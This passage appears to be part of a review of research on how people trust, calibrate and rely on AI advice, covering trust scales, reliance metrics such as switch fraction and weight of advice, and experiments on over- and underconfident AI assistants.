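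Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale in this way with 1,485 adults in the United States. Each participant watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and the AI worked well in one and failed in the other. In the videos where the AI worked well, the car drove safely through a city and the chatbot answered simple questions correctly. In the videos where it failed, the car approached a crosswalk and did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian, and the chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown.

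The scale passed the basic tests. Ratings of related statements agreed closely, and the average trust score was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one. The results for the cars were similar. However, almost anyone would notice that a chatbot is wrong about the colour of the sky. The scale clearly detects obvious failures, but it might not distinguish an AI that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time.

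There was less support for the idea that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single scale. Jian and colleagues had found correlations of −.95 to −.96 between the two, which made them look like exact opposites. In the new data, the correlation was −.70. Part of that correlation came from the videos, because a failing AI both lowered trust and raised distrust. The averages and spreads that Scharowski and colleagues report imply a correlation of only about −.46 among people who had watched the same video.

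Scharowski and colleagues then compared two statistical models of the ratings, one with a single dimension and one with separate dimensions for trust and distrust. The single-dimension model failed on all three measures of fit they had chosen. The two-dimension model passed on two but failed on the third, the root mean square error of approximation, which was .103, above the limit of .06. Trust was also more strongly correlated with positive emotions such as enthusiasm (.41) than distrust was (−.17).

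Wording could explain some of this. People sometimes misread or skip negative statements, so ratings of positive and negative statements can form two groups even if people have only one attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but consider two dimensions justified because theories of trust also distinguish it from distrust. Their data are a good reason to report two scores instead of one, but weaker evidence that people have two separate attitudes. A stricter test would also include trust statements with negative wording, such as "I would not hesitate to use this AI", and distrust statements with positive wording.

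### Asking people whether their own trust is calibrated

A trust score does not show whether a person's trust matches the AI's performance, but researchers can ask people about this too. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) did so by surveying 342 AI users in South Korea, most aged 30 or under. Each participant thought of one AI system they had used and rated statements about it from 1 to 5, including whether their trust matched its performance and whether they could judge when to trust it.

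People who trusted their system more also felt better calibrated. The correlation was .63, so differences in trust accounted for about 40% of the differences in felt calibration. In the same survey, trust depended more on how accurate people thought the system was than on how well they felt they understood it.

These answers cannot show whether anyone was calibrated, because Rehman did not measure the systems' performance or record which systems people had in mind. Suppose two people each believe that their AI is right 95% of the time and trust it accordingly, but one AI is right 95% of the time and the other only 70%. Both people would say that their trust matches their AI's performance, but the person using the less accurate AI would be wrong.

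It is also hard for people to say that their trust in an AI is inappropriate, because anyone who thought they trusted it too much would probably have started to trust it less. Someone who says that their trust is appropriate may therefore be reporting little more than that they believe their own opinion of the AI. Rehman notes that people who trust a system may feel confident in that trust even when it is excessive.

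A false sense of calibration could encourage over-reliance. In Rehman's survey, felt calibration correlated at .60 with how much people said they relied on the system. But one of the three statements about calibration was "I rely on the system appropriately", and this overlap in wording with the reliance measure may have strengthened the correlation.

People can also misjudge how well they do when they work with an AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues (2026) in which participants solved logical reasoning problems like those in law school admission tests. Using a language model raised their scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

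### Whether people can describe an AI's errors

Researchers who already know what an AI gets wrong can ask people about its errors and check their answers. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* with 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game that supports Alzheimer's research. Players watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

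The volunteers first judged videos alone. They then judged 40 videos with advice from an AI assistant and saw the right answer after each one. Finally, they judged another 40 with advice but without feedback. Half of the videos in each set showed a stall. The assistant was a simulation, so Inkpen and colleagues could decide which errors it made. It judged 30 of the 40 videos correctly in every group, but the kinds of errors it made differed. For one group, it mostly missed stalls. For another, it mostly raised false alarms, reporting stalls in flowing vessels. The third group had a balanced assistant that made both errors equally often.

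Afterwards, 72% of the volunteers were unsure or said they did not know what types of errors the assistant made. The volunteers also had to say whether it made more errors on stalled vessels, more on flowing vessels, or the same number on both. The table shows the assistant's errors in each set of 40 videos and how many volunteers gave each answer.

| Assistant | Errors on stalled vessels | Errors on flowing vessels | Said "more on stalled" | Said "equal" | Said "more on flowing" |
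|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Mostly missed stalls | 9 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Mostly raised false alarms | 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Most volunteers in every group answered "equal". This was correct for the balanced assistant but wrong for the other two. Of the 33 volunteers whose assistant mostly made one kind of error, only nine named the right kind. The feedback revealed ten errors, nine of them of the same kind, so they could have noticed the pattern, but only by keeping track of the assistant's errors while concentrating on the blood vessels.

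The volunteers also rated the assistant's performance higher after the videos without feedback (an average of 3.32 on a five-point scale) than after the videos with it (2.45), although the assistant was right 75% of the time in both sets. This is probably because, without feedback, volunteers no longer learned about the errors they had missed. If so, people's ratings of an AI depend partly on how many of its errors have been pointed out to them.

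An AI's stated confidence can also be too high or too low. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined whether people notice this. They asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in the first, 70% in the second and 80% in the third. After ten practice photographs without feedback, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident.

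Only 11 of the 42 participants with the overconfident AI (26%) recognised that it was overconfident, and 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI (29%) recognised that it was underconfident. They would have done slightly better by guessing at random among the three options. Most of them said the AI was well calibrated.

This is weak evidence that people cannot recognise overconfidence, because the participants seem to have taken the AI's confidence scores at face value for lack of a good way to check them. They got no feedback, so they could only compare the AI's answers with their own, and people working alone were right about 65% of the time. Even with feedback, ten photographs would have been too few. An AI that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time, so seven right answers do not prove that a confidence of 80% is too high.

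The scores nevertheless affected their choices. Over the next 30 photographs, participants with the overconfident AI switched to its answer in 41% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 28% for those with the well-calibrated AI. The two groups had given similar trust ratings before these photographs.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 participants in advance whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during the practice photographs. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly. The rest gave the wrong answer, even though they had read the right one and ticked a box to confirm they understood it.

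Knowing that the AI was overconfident did not measurably improve people's decisions. They switched to its wrong answers less often than participants in the first experiment (32% instead of 41%), but they also more often failed to switch to its right answers (80% instead of 73%). The 80% and 73% figures probably include cases in which people had already given the right answer themselves, so they overstate how often people rejected good advice. The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 8.0 percentage points, compared with 7.2 in the first experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants seem to have become more reluctant to accept any advice, but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

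Participants with an underconfident AI trusted its answers less when they knew that it was more accurate than it claimed, although this gave them reason to trust the answers more. Their average trust was 4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the first experiment. They may have taken the underconfidence as a sign that the AI was faulty in general. Feedback alone probably did not cause the drop, because trust barely changed among participants with the well-calibrated AI, who also received feedback. The information participants were given may also have been misleading, because it illustrated miscalibration with a gap of 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, when the real gap was 10.

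According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), current language models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who knows only that a model is "overconfident" might therefore doubt it on the easiest tasks, where it is more reliable than its confidence suggests.

### Predicting whether a language model will be right

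Users have to decide whether to rely on an AI for a particular question, which is different from answering questions about its errors in general. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to get a test question right, before they saw an answer. The questions covered subjects such as mathematics, literature and law. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate.

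Suppose b(x) is a person's estimate that the model will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′) is the same person's estimate after seeing the model's answer to question x′. The change in belief is then

Δ = b(x | x′) − b(x).

If someone thinks a model has a 60% chance of solving an algebra problem, and raises this estimate to 75% after seeing it solve a geometry problem, their Δ is 15 percentage points.

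Δ was zero for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so people did not treat one answer as evidence about the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a program to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 examples in total. They then tested several programs on predicting when people would change their estimates. The best was BERT, an early language model, which was given the text of both questions and whether the AI had answered the first correctly. Its success suggests that people use the content of questions as a cue fairly consistently.

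The participants' estimates were about an unnamed, hypothetical model, so they were not right or wrong in themselves, since a small model might fail a question that a large one can answer. Vafa and colleagues instead examined how well particular models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. This depends on both which questions the model can answer and which ones people think it can answer.

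A more capable model can then produce worse results if its errors are harder to anticipate. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user of the first model may soon discover its limits and give it only arithmetic, so all of its answers are right. A user of the second may see it solve hard problems and conclude that it can do any mathematics. If this user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

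Something similar happened with real models in 2024. When mistakes had minor consequences, larger models did better on the questions that people would choose for them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because people saw a few good answers and overestimated how well the models would answer other questions.

People have more information for judging an answer once they can read it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 participants questions with answers and explanations from three language models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Two of the models answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and the third answered trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

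Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The models answered 50%, 55% and 63% of the questions correctly. These figures were probably lower than usual because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The participants may have had reasonable expectations of language models in general but failed to notice that these questions were unusually difficult for the models. Most participants were not experts in the subjects and could not easily have checked the answers.

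Steyvers and colleagues also compared people's estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. Users normally do not see this number and have to judge from the text. How certain the explanation sounded and how long it was both affected their estimates. People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, even when these answers were no more accurate. Length also did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, according to Koch's summary of the study.

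In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched a model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People can therefore make use of doubt when it is expressed about the answers more likely to be wrong. The general warning in Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, did not tell participants which answers to doubt. But matching the wording to a model's internal confidence helps only to the extent that this confidence tracks accuracy. If a model is overconfident on hard questions, as *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found, the wording will mislead users on the questions where they most need a warning.

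### What people may have learned but cannot report

Most of Inkpen and colleagues' volunteers could not say what their assistant got wrong, but they may still have learned something useful about its errors that the question about stalled and flowing vessels did not cover. For example, a volunteer might have noticed that the assistant did worse on grainy videos without knowing whether it made more errors on stalled or flowing vessels.

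"Equal" was also a natural answer for someone with only a vague impression. Among volunteers whose assistant mostly made one kind of error, 12 did not answer "equal", and nine of them chose the right kind. If all 12 had been guessing, the chance of at least nine being right would have been about 7%, so this is only weak evidence that some volunteers had noticed the pattern.

Five volunteers said they paid attention to their assistant mainly when it reported a stall. Inkpen and colleagues quote two of them, both of whom had the assistant that mostly missed stalls. The habit suited this assistant, because when it reported a stall it was right 11 times out of 12, so it made sense to look again. Neither quoted comment mentions how reliable these reports were. The two volunteers may have sensed this, or they may simply have been worried about missing stalls themselves.

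The volunteers' choices may reflect how well they could already judge the vessels, rather than anything they learned about the assistant. They accepted about 52% of the wrong advice from the assistant that mostly missed stalls, but only 32% from the one that mostly raised false alarms, perhaps because they had learned to doubt reports of stalls. However, they were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones before they ever saw the assistant. When they worked alone, volunteers whose assistant would later miss stalls missed 44% of the stalls themselves, while those whose assistant would later raise false alarms mistook only 23% of the flowing vessels for stalled ones. This difference is about as large as the difference in wrong advice accepted, so the volunteers could have rejected more false alarms simply because they could see that the blood was flowing.

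A better test would separate what volunteers know about blood vessels from what they know about the assistant. Researchers could show them new videos with the right answers and ask them to predict whether the assistant would get each one wrong, so skill at judging vessels would give no advantage. If volunteers expected more errors on the kind of vessel that their own assistant had got wrong, they would have learned its weakness. If some predicted these errors correctly but still said that the assistant made errors equally often on each kind of vessel, they would know more about it than they could put into words.

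## What people do with right and wrong AI advice

Someone who cannot describe an AI's errors may still reject its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Researchers can see this in people's choices, so many count how often people follow an AI instead of asking what they think of it. They first have to decide which choices to count, and the usual scores can rate the same person quite differently.

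### Scores for reliance

In a hypothetical experiment, a user judges 100 cases with two possible answers, sees the AI's advice on each and then gives a final answer. The user's first answers are right in 70 cases and the AI's advice is right in 80. Their errors are independent, so the user's first answer is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong.

| User's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer same as the AI's | Final answer different |
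|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 | 0 |

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for four scores that researchers can compute from such counts:

- Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers = 86 ÷ 100 = 86%
- Switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement = 24 ÷ 38 = 63%
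- Relative AI reliance = right advice adopted after a wrong first answer ÷ all right advice that contradicted a wrong first answer = 18 ÷ 24 = 75%
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that wrong advice contradicted = 8 ÷ 14 = 57%

The agreement fraction overstates how much the advice influenced the user. The user and the AI agreed in 62 cases before the user saw any advice, so someone who ignored the AI would still score 62%. An expert who was right 95% of the time and ignored the AI would score 77%.

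The switch fraction leaves out those 62 cases but counts switches to right and wrong answers the same. Suppose a second user also switches 24 times, 15 to a right answer and nine to a wrong one. This user's switch fraction is also 63%, but only 76 of the final answers are right, compared with 82 for the first user and 80 for the AI alone.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance measure responses to right and wrong advice separately, but neither is informative without the other. A user who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a user who never switches scores the reverse. If someone switches at random, their two scores add up to about 100%. If one user's scores add up to 132% and another's to 98%, only the user with 132% seems to tell right advice from wrong when they disagree with the AI.

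A user can get a high total without knowing anything about the AI. People are often less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. If they switch to the AI's answer whenever they feel unsure, they will adopt a lot of right advice and keep many right answers without considering whether the advice is sound.

Both scores count only disagreements, so they exclude the six cases in which the user and the AI were both wrong. These six cases make up half of the 12 wrong answers that the user ends up sharing with the AI, and they may be the hardest to catch, because the AI's advice seems to confirm the user's mistake. When a question has more than two options, the scores also exclude cases in which the user and the AI choose different wrong answers.

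The scores can also depend on very few decisions. In a study by He and colleagues, people answered logic questions in batches of six, and the AI was wrong about two in each batch. A participant's relative self-reliance for a batch was therefore based on at most two decisions, and someone whose first answers to both of those questions were wrong had no score.

For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

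weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone values a house at £200,000, the AI says £300,000 and the person settles on £225,000, the weight of advice is 0.25, because they moved a quarter of the way to the AI's figure. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its figure. The weight is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. It also doesn't show whether moving towards the AI was a good idea, since a person who always goes halfway has a weight of 0.5 whether the advice is excellent or terrible.

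How people use advice also depends on how good they think they are at the task. Among the 249 participants in He and colleagues' 2023 experiment, those who overestimated their own performance relied less on the AI. A tutorial that showed participants their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. However, those who had underestimated themselves relied on the AI less appropriately after the tutorial, perhaps because they now thought they were better than it. Fernandes and colleagues found in 2026 that people also misjudge their own performance when they work with language models.

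### Learning to correct for biased confidence

A single score can hide changes over time. In the 2024 experiment with city photographs, most people failed to recognise an overconfident AI after ten examples without feedback. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people learn to correct for such biases when they get feedback and more practice.

The 200 online participants each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw the AI's answer for which colour had the most dots, along with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned one cent for each correct judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so watching carefully did not help, and the confidence score was the only clue. The AI was right half the time, so always accepting or always rejecting its answers would do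 no better than chance.

Li and Steyvers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the AI. The table shows the typical confidence of each version and how often participants judged it correctly in the first and last ten trials.

| AI's confidence | When right | When wrong | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
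| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct almost completely for the AI's overconfidence and underconfidence. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% in the last ten trials. They accepted 92% of its right answers in those same trials, so they were not simply becoming more suspicious.

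The reversed AI, which was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence, was the hardest to learn. Participants started below chance because they assumed that high confidence meant a right answer, and many never dropped this assumption. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the group judged correctly no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in the other three groups.

Li and Steyvers explain the difference with a model of how people translate the AI's reported confidence, c, into their own estimate, v, of the chance that it is right:

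log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is a person's baseline trust, and w is how strongly they respond to the confidence score. According to the model, participants started with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69. When the AI reported 50% confidence, they thought it had a 65% chance of being right, and when it reported 90%, they thought it had an 89% chance.

After each trial, people compare this estimate with what happened. If g is 1 when the AI was right and 0 when it was wrong, their prediction error is g − v. They then adjust both numbers:

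new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The learning rates α and β determine how much a person changes their mind, and in the full model they also depend on whether the AI was right. If both are 0.1 and the AI is wrong after reporting 90% confidence, b falls to 0.51 and w to 0.49. The next time the AI reports 90%, the person will estimate its chance of being right at 83% instead of 89%.

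People can correct for overconfidence mainly by lowering b. To correct for the reversed AI, they have to make w negative, which means giving up the assumption that a confident AI is more likely to be right. Participants who learned to do this ended with an average w of −2.15, while the others ended with 0.01. The others had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that the AI was right, but had not started treating it as a sign that the AI was wrong.

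These conditions were unusually good for learning. The AI's confidence differed so much between right and wrong answers that an ideal user could have judged 97% of them correctly, and participants had no opinions about the dots to distract them. At work, people may wait weeks for feedback or never get it. The experiment shows that people can learn to correct for a consistent bias, but they may well fail to with a real system.

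The learning curves also don't show whether people worked out a rule, such as "it's usually wrong below 75%", or developed a feeling for when to doubt the AI. The average could improve gradually because people slowly develop an intuition, or because each person discovers a rule suddenly but at a different time.

### How errors on one task affect reliance on another

Most AI systems do more than one job, and people may judge how well a system does one job by its mistakes on another. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) examined this in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*. Their 611 online participants played farmers and predicted how much water two fictional crops needed. The prediction was easy for one crop because participants learned that its water needs depended mainly on wind speed. For the other, they had to find the pattern themselves.

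Participants first studied 20 past predictions by the AI for each crop and then made ten practice predictions with feedback. In the final ten rounds they decided, separately for each crop, whether to use their own prediction or the AI's, which they could not see. They earned more if the prediction they chose was accurate. The AI was as good as possible at both crops for some participants and made large or frequent errors on one crop for others.

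The AI's errors on the hard crop made people less willing to use it for the easy one, although it was just as good at the easy crop as before. The share of easy predictions that people handed over fell from 46% to 35% in the version of the experiment where the weather caused small random variations in every round, and from 52% to 41% in the other version, where the variations were rare but large. These choices cost the participants money, because their own predictions for the easy crop were off by about 8 or 9 units on average and the AI's by 2.5 to 3.

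Errors on the easy crop could instead make people rely more on the AI for the hard crop. In the version with rare, large variations, the share of hard predictions that people handed over to the AI rose from 71% without these errors to 82% with them. Erlei and colleagues had not expected this increase. The errors may have made the AI look like a specialist in the hard crop. In the other version, the share fell from 78% to 73%, which could be due to chance.

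Treating an error as a warning about other tasks can be sensible, especially if the tasks are similar and people know little about the system. These participants had better evidence, because they had seen 30 of the AI's predictions for each crop. Some of them seem to have understood this evidence without acting on it. In the version with rare, large variations, errors on the hard crop did not measurably change people's estimates of the AI's accuracy on the easy crop, but people still used the AI less for the easy crop. When errors on the easy crop made people use the AI more for the hard one, they rated it as less trustworthy overall, so anyone looking only at a general trust rating would have wrongly inferred that they used it less.

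*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) extended this research to AI that produces diagrams from written instructions. Such systems can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. The 577 participants watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong, with the errors in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

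Participants then said how much they would pay to use the AI for a new diagram, knowing that they would receive 50 cents if it succeeded. They could use it only if a randomly drawn price was no higher than their bid. They then paid that price rather than their bid, so they had no reason to bid less than the AI was worth to them.

Participants rightly relied on the AI less after seeing more errors, but only slightly. They bid an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the AI to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. But participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so they may have bid less because they doubted their own skill.

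Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. People's expectations of AI, measured by questionnaire, fell slightly more after errors on simple diagrams, so attitudes and choices changed differently, as they had in the farming experiment.

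### Using agreement in place of feedback

People who get no feedback can still test an AI on questions they know the answers to. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 300 people judged an AI's labels for familiar things, such as cats and circles, and unfamiliar ones, such as rare animals and invented shapes. They never learned whether their judgements were correct, but almost all of them could see when the AI mistook a rectangle for a circle.

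Participants were more likely to accept the AI's label for an unfamiliar item if it had been right about the familiar item before it. The odds of accepting were 1.62 times as high after a correct answer as after a mistake for shapes, and 1.56 times as high for animals. For example, someone who accepted half of the shape labels after a mistake would accept about 62% after a correct answer. This strategy works only if the AI's accuracy on familiar items predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In both tasks, participants judged the unfamiliar labels correctly only about half of the time, so the strategy did little to help them pick out the wrong ones.

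Even people who are not certain of any answer can learn something from how often an AI agrees with them. Suppose a question has two options, the user is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90%-accurate AI on 66% of questions and with a 60%-accurate one on 54%. The user can therefore discover which AI is better from how often each agrees with them, without knowing the right answers. But a 30-point difference in accuracy produces only a 12-point difference in agreement, which could take many questions to notice. A user who is right half of the time will agree with any AI on 50% of questions, so they can't compare AIs this way.

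Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out that people who judge an adviser's accuracy by how often it agrees with them will underestimate a good adviser. The user in the example would estimate the 90%-accurate AI's accuracy at 66%. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do better by giving more weight to agreement on questions where they feel confident.

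To see why this helps, suppose the same user feels sure about half of the questions and gets 90% of them right, but only guesses on the other half. When the user feels sure, the better AI will agree with the user 82% of the time and the worse one 58%, a difference of 24 points instead of 12. When the user guesses, both AIs will agree with the user half of the time. A feeling of confidence can therefore take the place of feedback, even if the person cannot say where the feeling comes from.

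Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea with virtual human advisers instead of AI. In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots and received advice from four advisers, who were right 80% or 60% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong. The more accurate advisers influenced people's answers more, with or without this feedback.

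The method fails when the user and the adviser make the same mistakes. In a second experiment with another 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung independently varied how often advisers were right and how often they agreed with the participant. One adviser was right 60% of the time and agreed with the participant 80% of the time, because it usually repeated the participant's errors. Another was right 80% of the time and agreed with the participant 60% of the time.

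Participants without feedback rated advisers who agreed with them as more competent, and the advisers' accuracy had no measurable effect on these ratings. But both agreement and accuracy affected how much an adviser swayed their answers, so they may have learned more about the advisers than their ratings showed. The evidence for this is weak, because the group had only 23 people and the effect of accuracy on their answers was small and just at the usual limit of statistical significance (p = .05). Even participants with feedback were swayed more by advisers who agreed with them.

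An AI can also share its users' mistakes. A language model may have learned a popular misconception from its training texts, and a user who believes the same thing will see its answer as a sign of quality. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would not detect this problem because they exclude cases where the user and the AI agree from the start.

### What kinds of intuition people use

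Scores measure how often people reject advice but not how they decide to reject it. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to think aloud while they used an AI to predict incomes and classify biographies. Participants saw two kinds of explanation for the AI's predictions. One showed how much each feature, such as a person's education, contributed to the prediction. The other showed two similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's predictions for them and the right answers.

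Chen and colleagues found three kinds of intuition that led people to override the AI:

- Intuition about the outcome. A participant had a strong opinion about the right answer and the AI disagreed.
- Intuition about features. The explanation showed that the AI had relied on something the participant considered irrelevant, or had ignored something important.
- Intuition about the AI's limitations. A participant thought that the AI was unreliable for this kind of case.

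Explanations based on features did not improve people's decisions and led people to follow more wrong predictions. People who instead saw cases similar to the one they were judging did better than either people or the AI alone. Seeing similar cases interfered less with how people normally form an opinion. It could also show them that the AI had been wrong about those cases, which gave them a reason to doubt its current prediction.

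Chen and colleagues use "intuition" for any belief or rule of thumb that people bring to a decision, including professional knowledge, so much of what they recorded was explicit judgement, such as a remark that the AI had overlooked someone's job. Thinking aloud cannot capture reasons that people can't put into words, and it may have made participants think harder than usual. The advantage of the similar cases was found in an exploratory analysis of a small group.

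Later research gives little sign that explanations in general help people spot errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-workers in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, also from 2026, explanations in ordinary language did not make people measurably better at overriding wrong advice. Particular kinds of explanation, such as similar cases with their correct answers, may still work better than others.

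### Missing an error or going along with it

When people follow wrong advice, they may have missed the error, or they may have noticed it and followed the advice anyway. Vicente and Matute's first experiment illustrates how hard it is to tell which. They asked 175 students to classify pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased by whether most of the cells were dark or light. The students first had to pass a practice test, which showed that they could do the task without help. The students then classified 60 pictures with an AI's recommendation above each one. The AI was always wrong about the ten pictures with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

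One group received no information about the AI's accuracy. These students made more errors on the ten pictures as the task went on, but far fewer on similar pictures once the AI was gone. When Vicente and Matute later asked them how often the AI had been wrong, their average estimate was 22.3%, somewhat above the true rate of 16.7%. The students evidently knew that the AI made mistakes but were still influenced by them.

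Several explanations fit these results. The students may have read some recommendations without looking closely at the picture, and so missed those errors but caught others. The recommendation may have made a picture with slightly more light cells look darker than it was. Or the students may have seen that a recommendation was wrong but assumed the AI knew better. In each case, the data would show a student following wrong advice.

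The same limitation applies to Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on detecting deception, in which even random highlighting made people follow the AI more often. Participants may have taken the highlighting as evidence and stopped looking for errors, or they may have doubted the AI and followed it anyway.

Following the AI despite doubts could even be the best choice in that experiment, because the AI was right 87% of the time. Suppose a participant had felt uneasy about 60% of the AI's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, they would have felt uneasy about roughly eight wrong ones and 17 right ones. The AI would still have been right about two-thirds of the time when they felt uneasy, so they would have made the most correct decisions by always following it. They would then have had the same reliance scores as someone who noticed nothing, even though their unease was a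 real sign of error, three times as common with wrong answers as with right ones.

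## Experiments that compare ratings with choices

Ratings can reveal doubts that people do not act on, so some researchers collect ratings and choices from the same people. A mismatch between the two suggests that people know more about the AI than they can put into words only when their choices respond to the quality of its advice and their ratings do not. Experiments have found the reverse, in which ratings respond to the quality of the advice but choices do not, at least as often.

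### Trust ratings that fell and did not recover

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested what happens when an AI's advice gets worse and then improves. They measured both the trust people reported and what people did, because earlier research, including work by Papenmeier and colleagues in 2019 and 2022, had suggested that the two may differ.

The four experiments had 131 participants in total. In two of them, participants sorted coloured shapes into two types, using a rule they had to work out from examples. In the other two, they judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real photographs or AI-generated. Each task had a laboratory version and an online version.

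Participants first classified 216 images alone. In a second session they classified 216 images with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Peters and Scharlau had made up the advice so they could control its accuracy. It was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Over the next 72 its accuracy fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and for the last 72 it returned to 90%. Five times during the session, participants rated how much they trusted, distrusted and used the advice, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

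Participants noticed the decline and reported less trust and more distrust after the drops to 60% and 45%. (The paper's abstract mistakenly swaps these two changes.) The first drop, to 75%, had no clear effect on the ratings. When the advice improved again, trust and distrust did not measurably return to their earlier levels.

Performance did recover. Peters and Scharlau used d′ to measure how well participants told the two kinds of image apart, not how well they told right advice from wrong. It was 2.0 before the errors, 1.3 to 1.4 during them and 2.0 afterwards. For someone with no preference for either answer, these scores correspond to about 84%, 75% and 84% correct. Always following the advice would have been right about 90%, 60% and 90% of the time. Participants therefore did worse than the AI when its accuracy was high and better when its accuracy was low, so they must have overruled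 many of its errors.

Peters and Scharlau conclude that people used the advice as much after the errors as before. This is plausible, because participants also said that their use of it had returned to its earlier level. But the performance scores alone do not prove it, because participants could have used the advice less and still done equally well if practice had made them better at classifying the images.

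Although average trust and average performance diverged after the errors, participants who reported more trust still accepted more advice overall. They also gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice, as one would expect if they followed both more readily.

The experiments also tested whether people do better when they are told to be cautious. All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but could make mistakes. Half also read that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it, and that human intuition is a useful sign of errors that are not obvious. This advice did not help. Participants who received it improved their d′ by 0.85 compared with working alone, and the others improved by 0.89. Only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version with shapes, showed any benefit from the advice.

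If the warning had any effect, it mostly made people more reluctant to accept advice. It didn't clearly help them resist wrong advice, which lowered d′ by 0.64 among those who had read the warning and by 0.68 among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. There was stronger evidence that it reduced the benefit of right advice, which raised d′ by about 1.4 with the warning and 1.5 without it.

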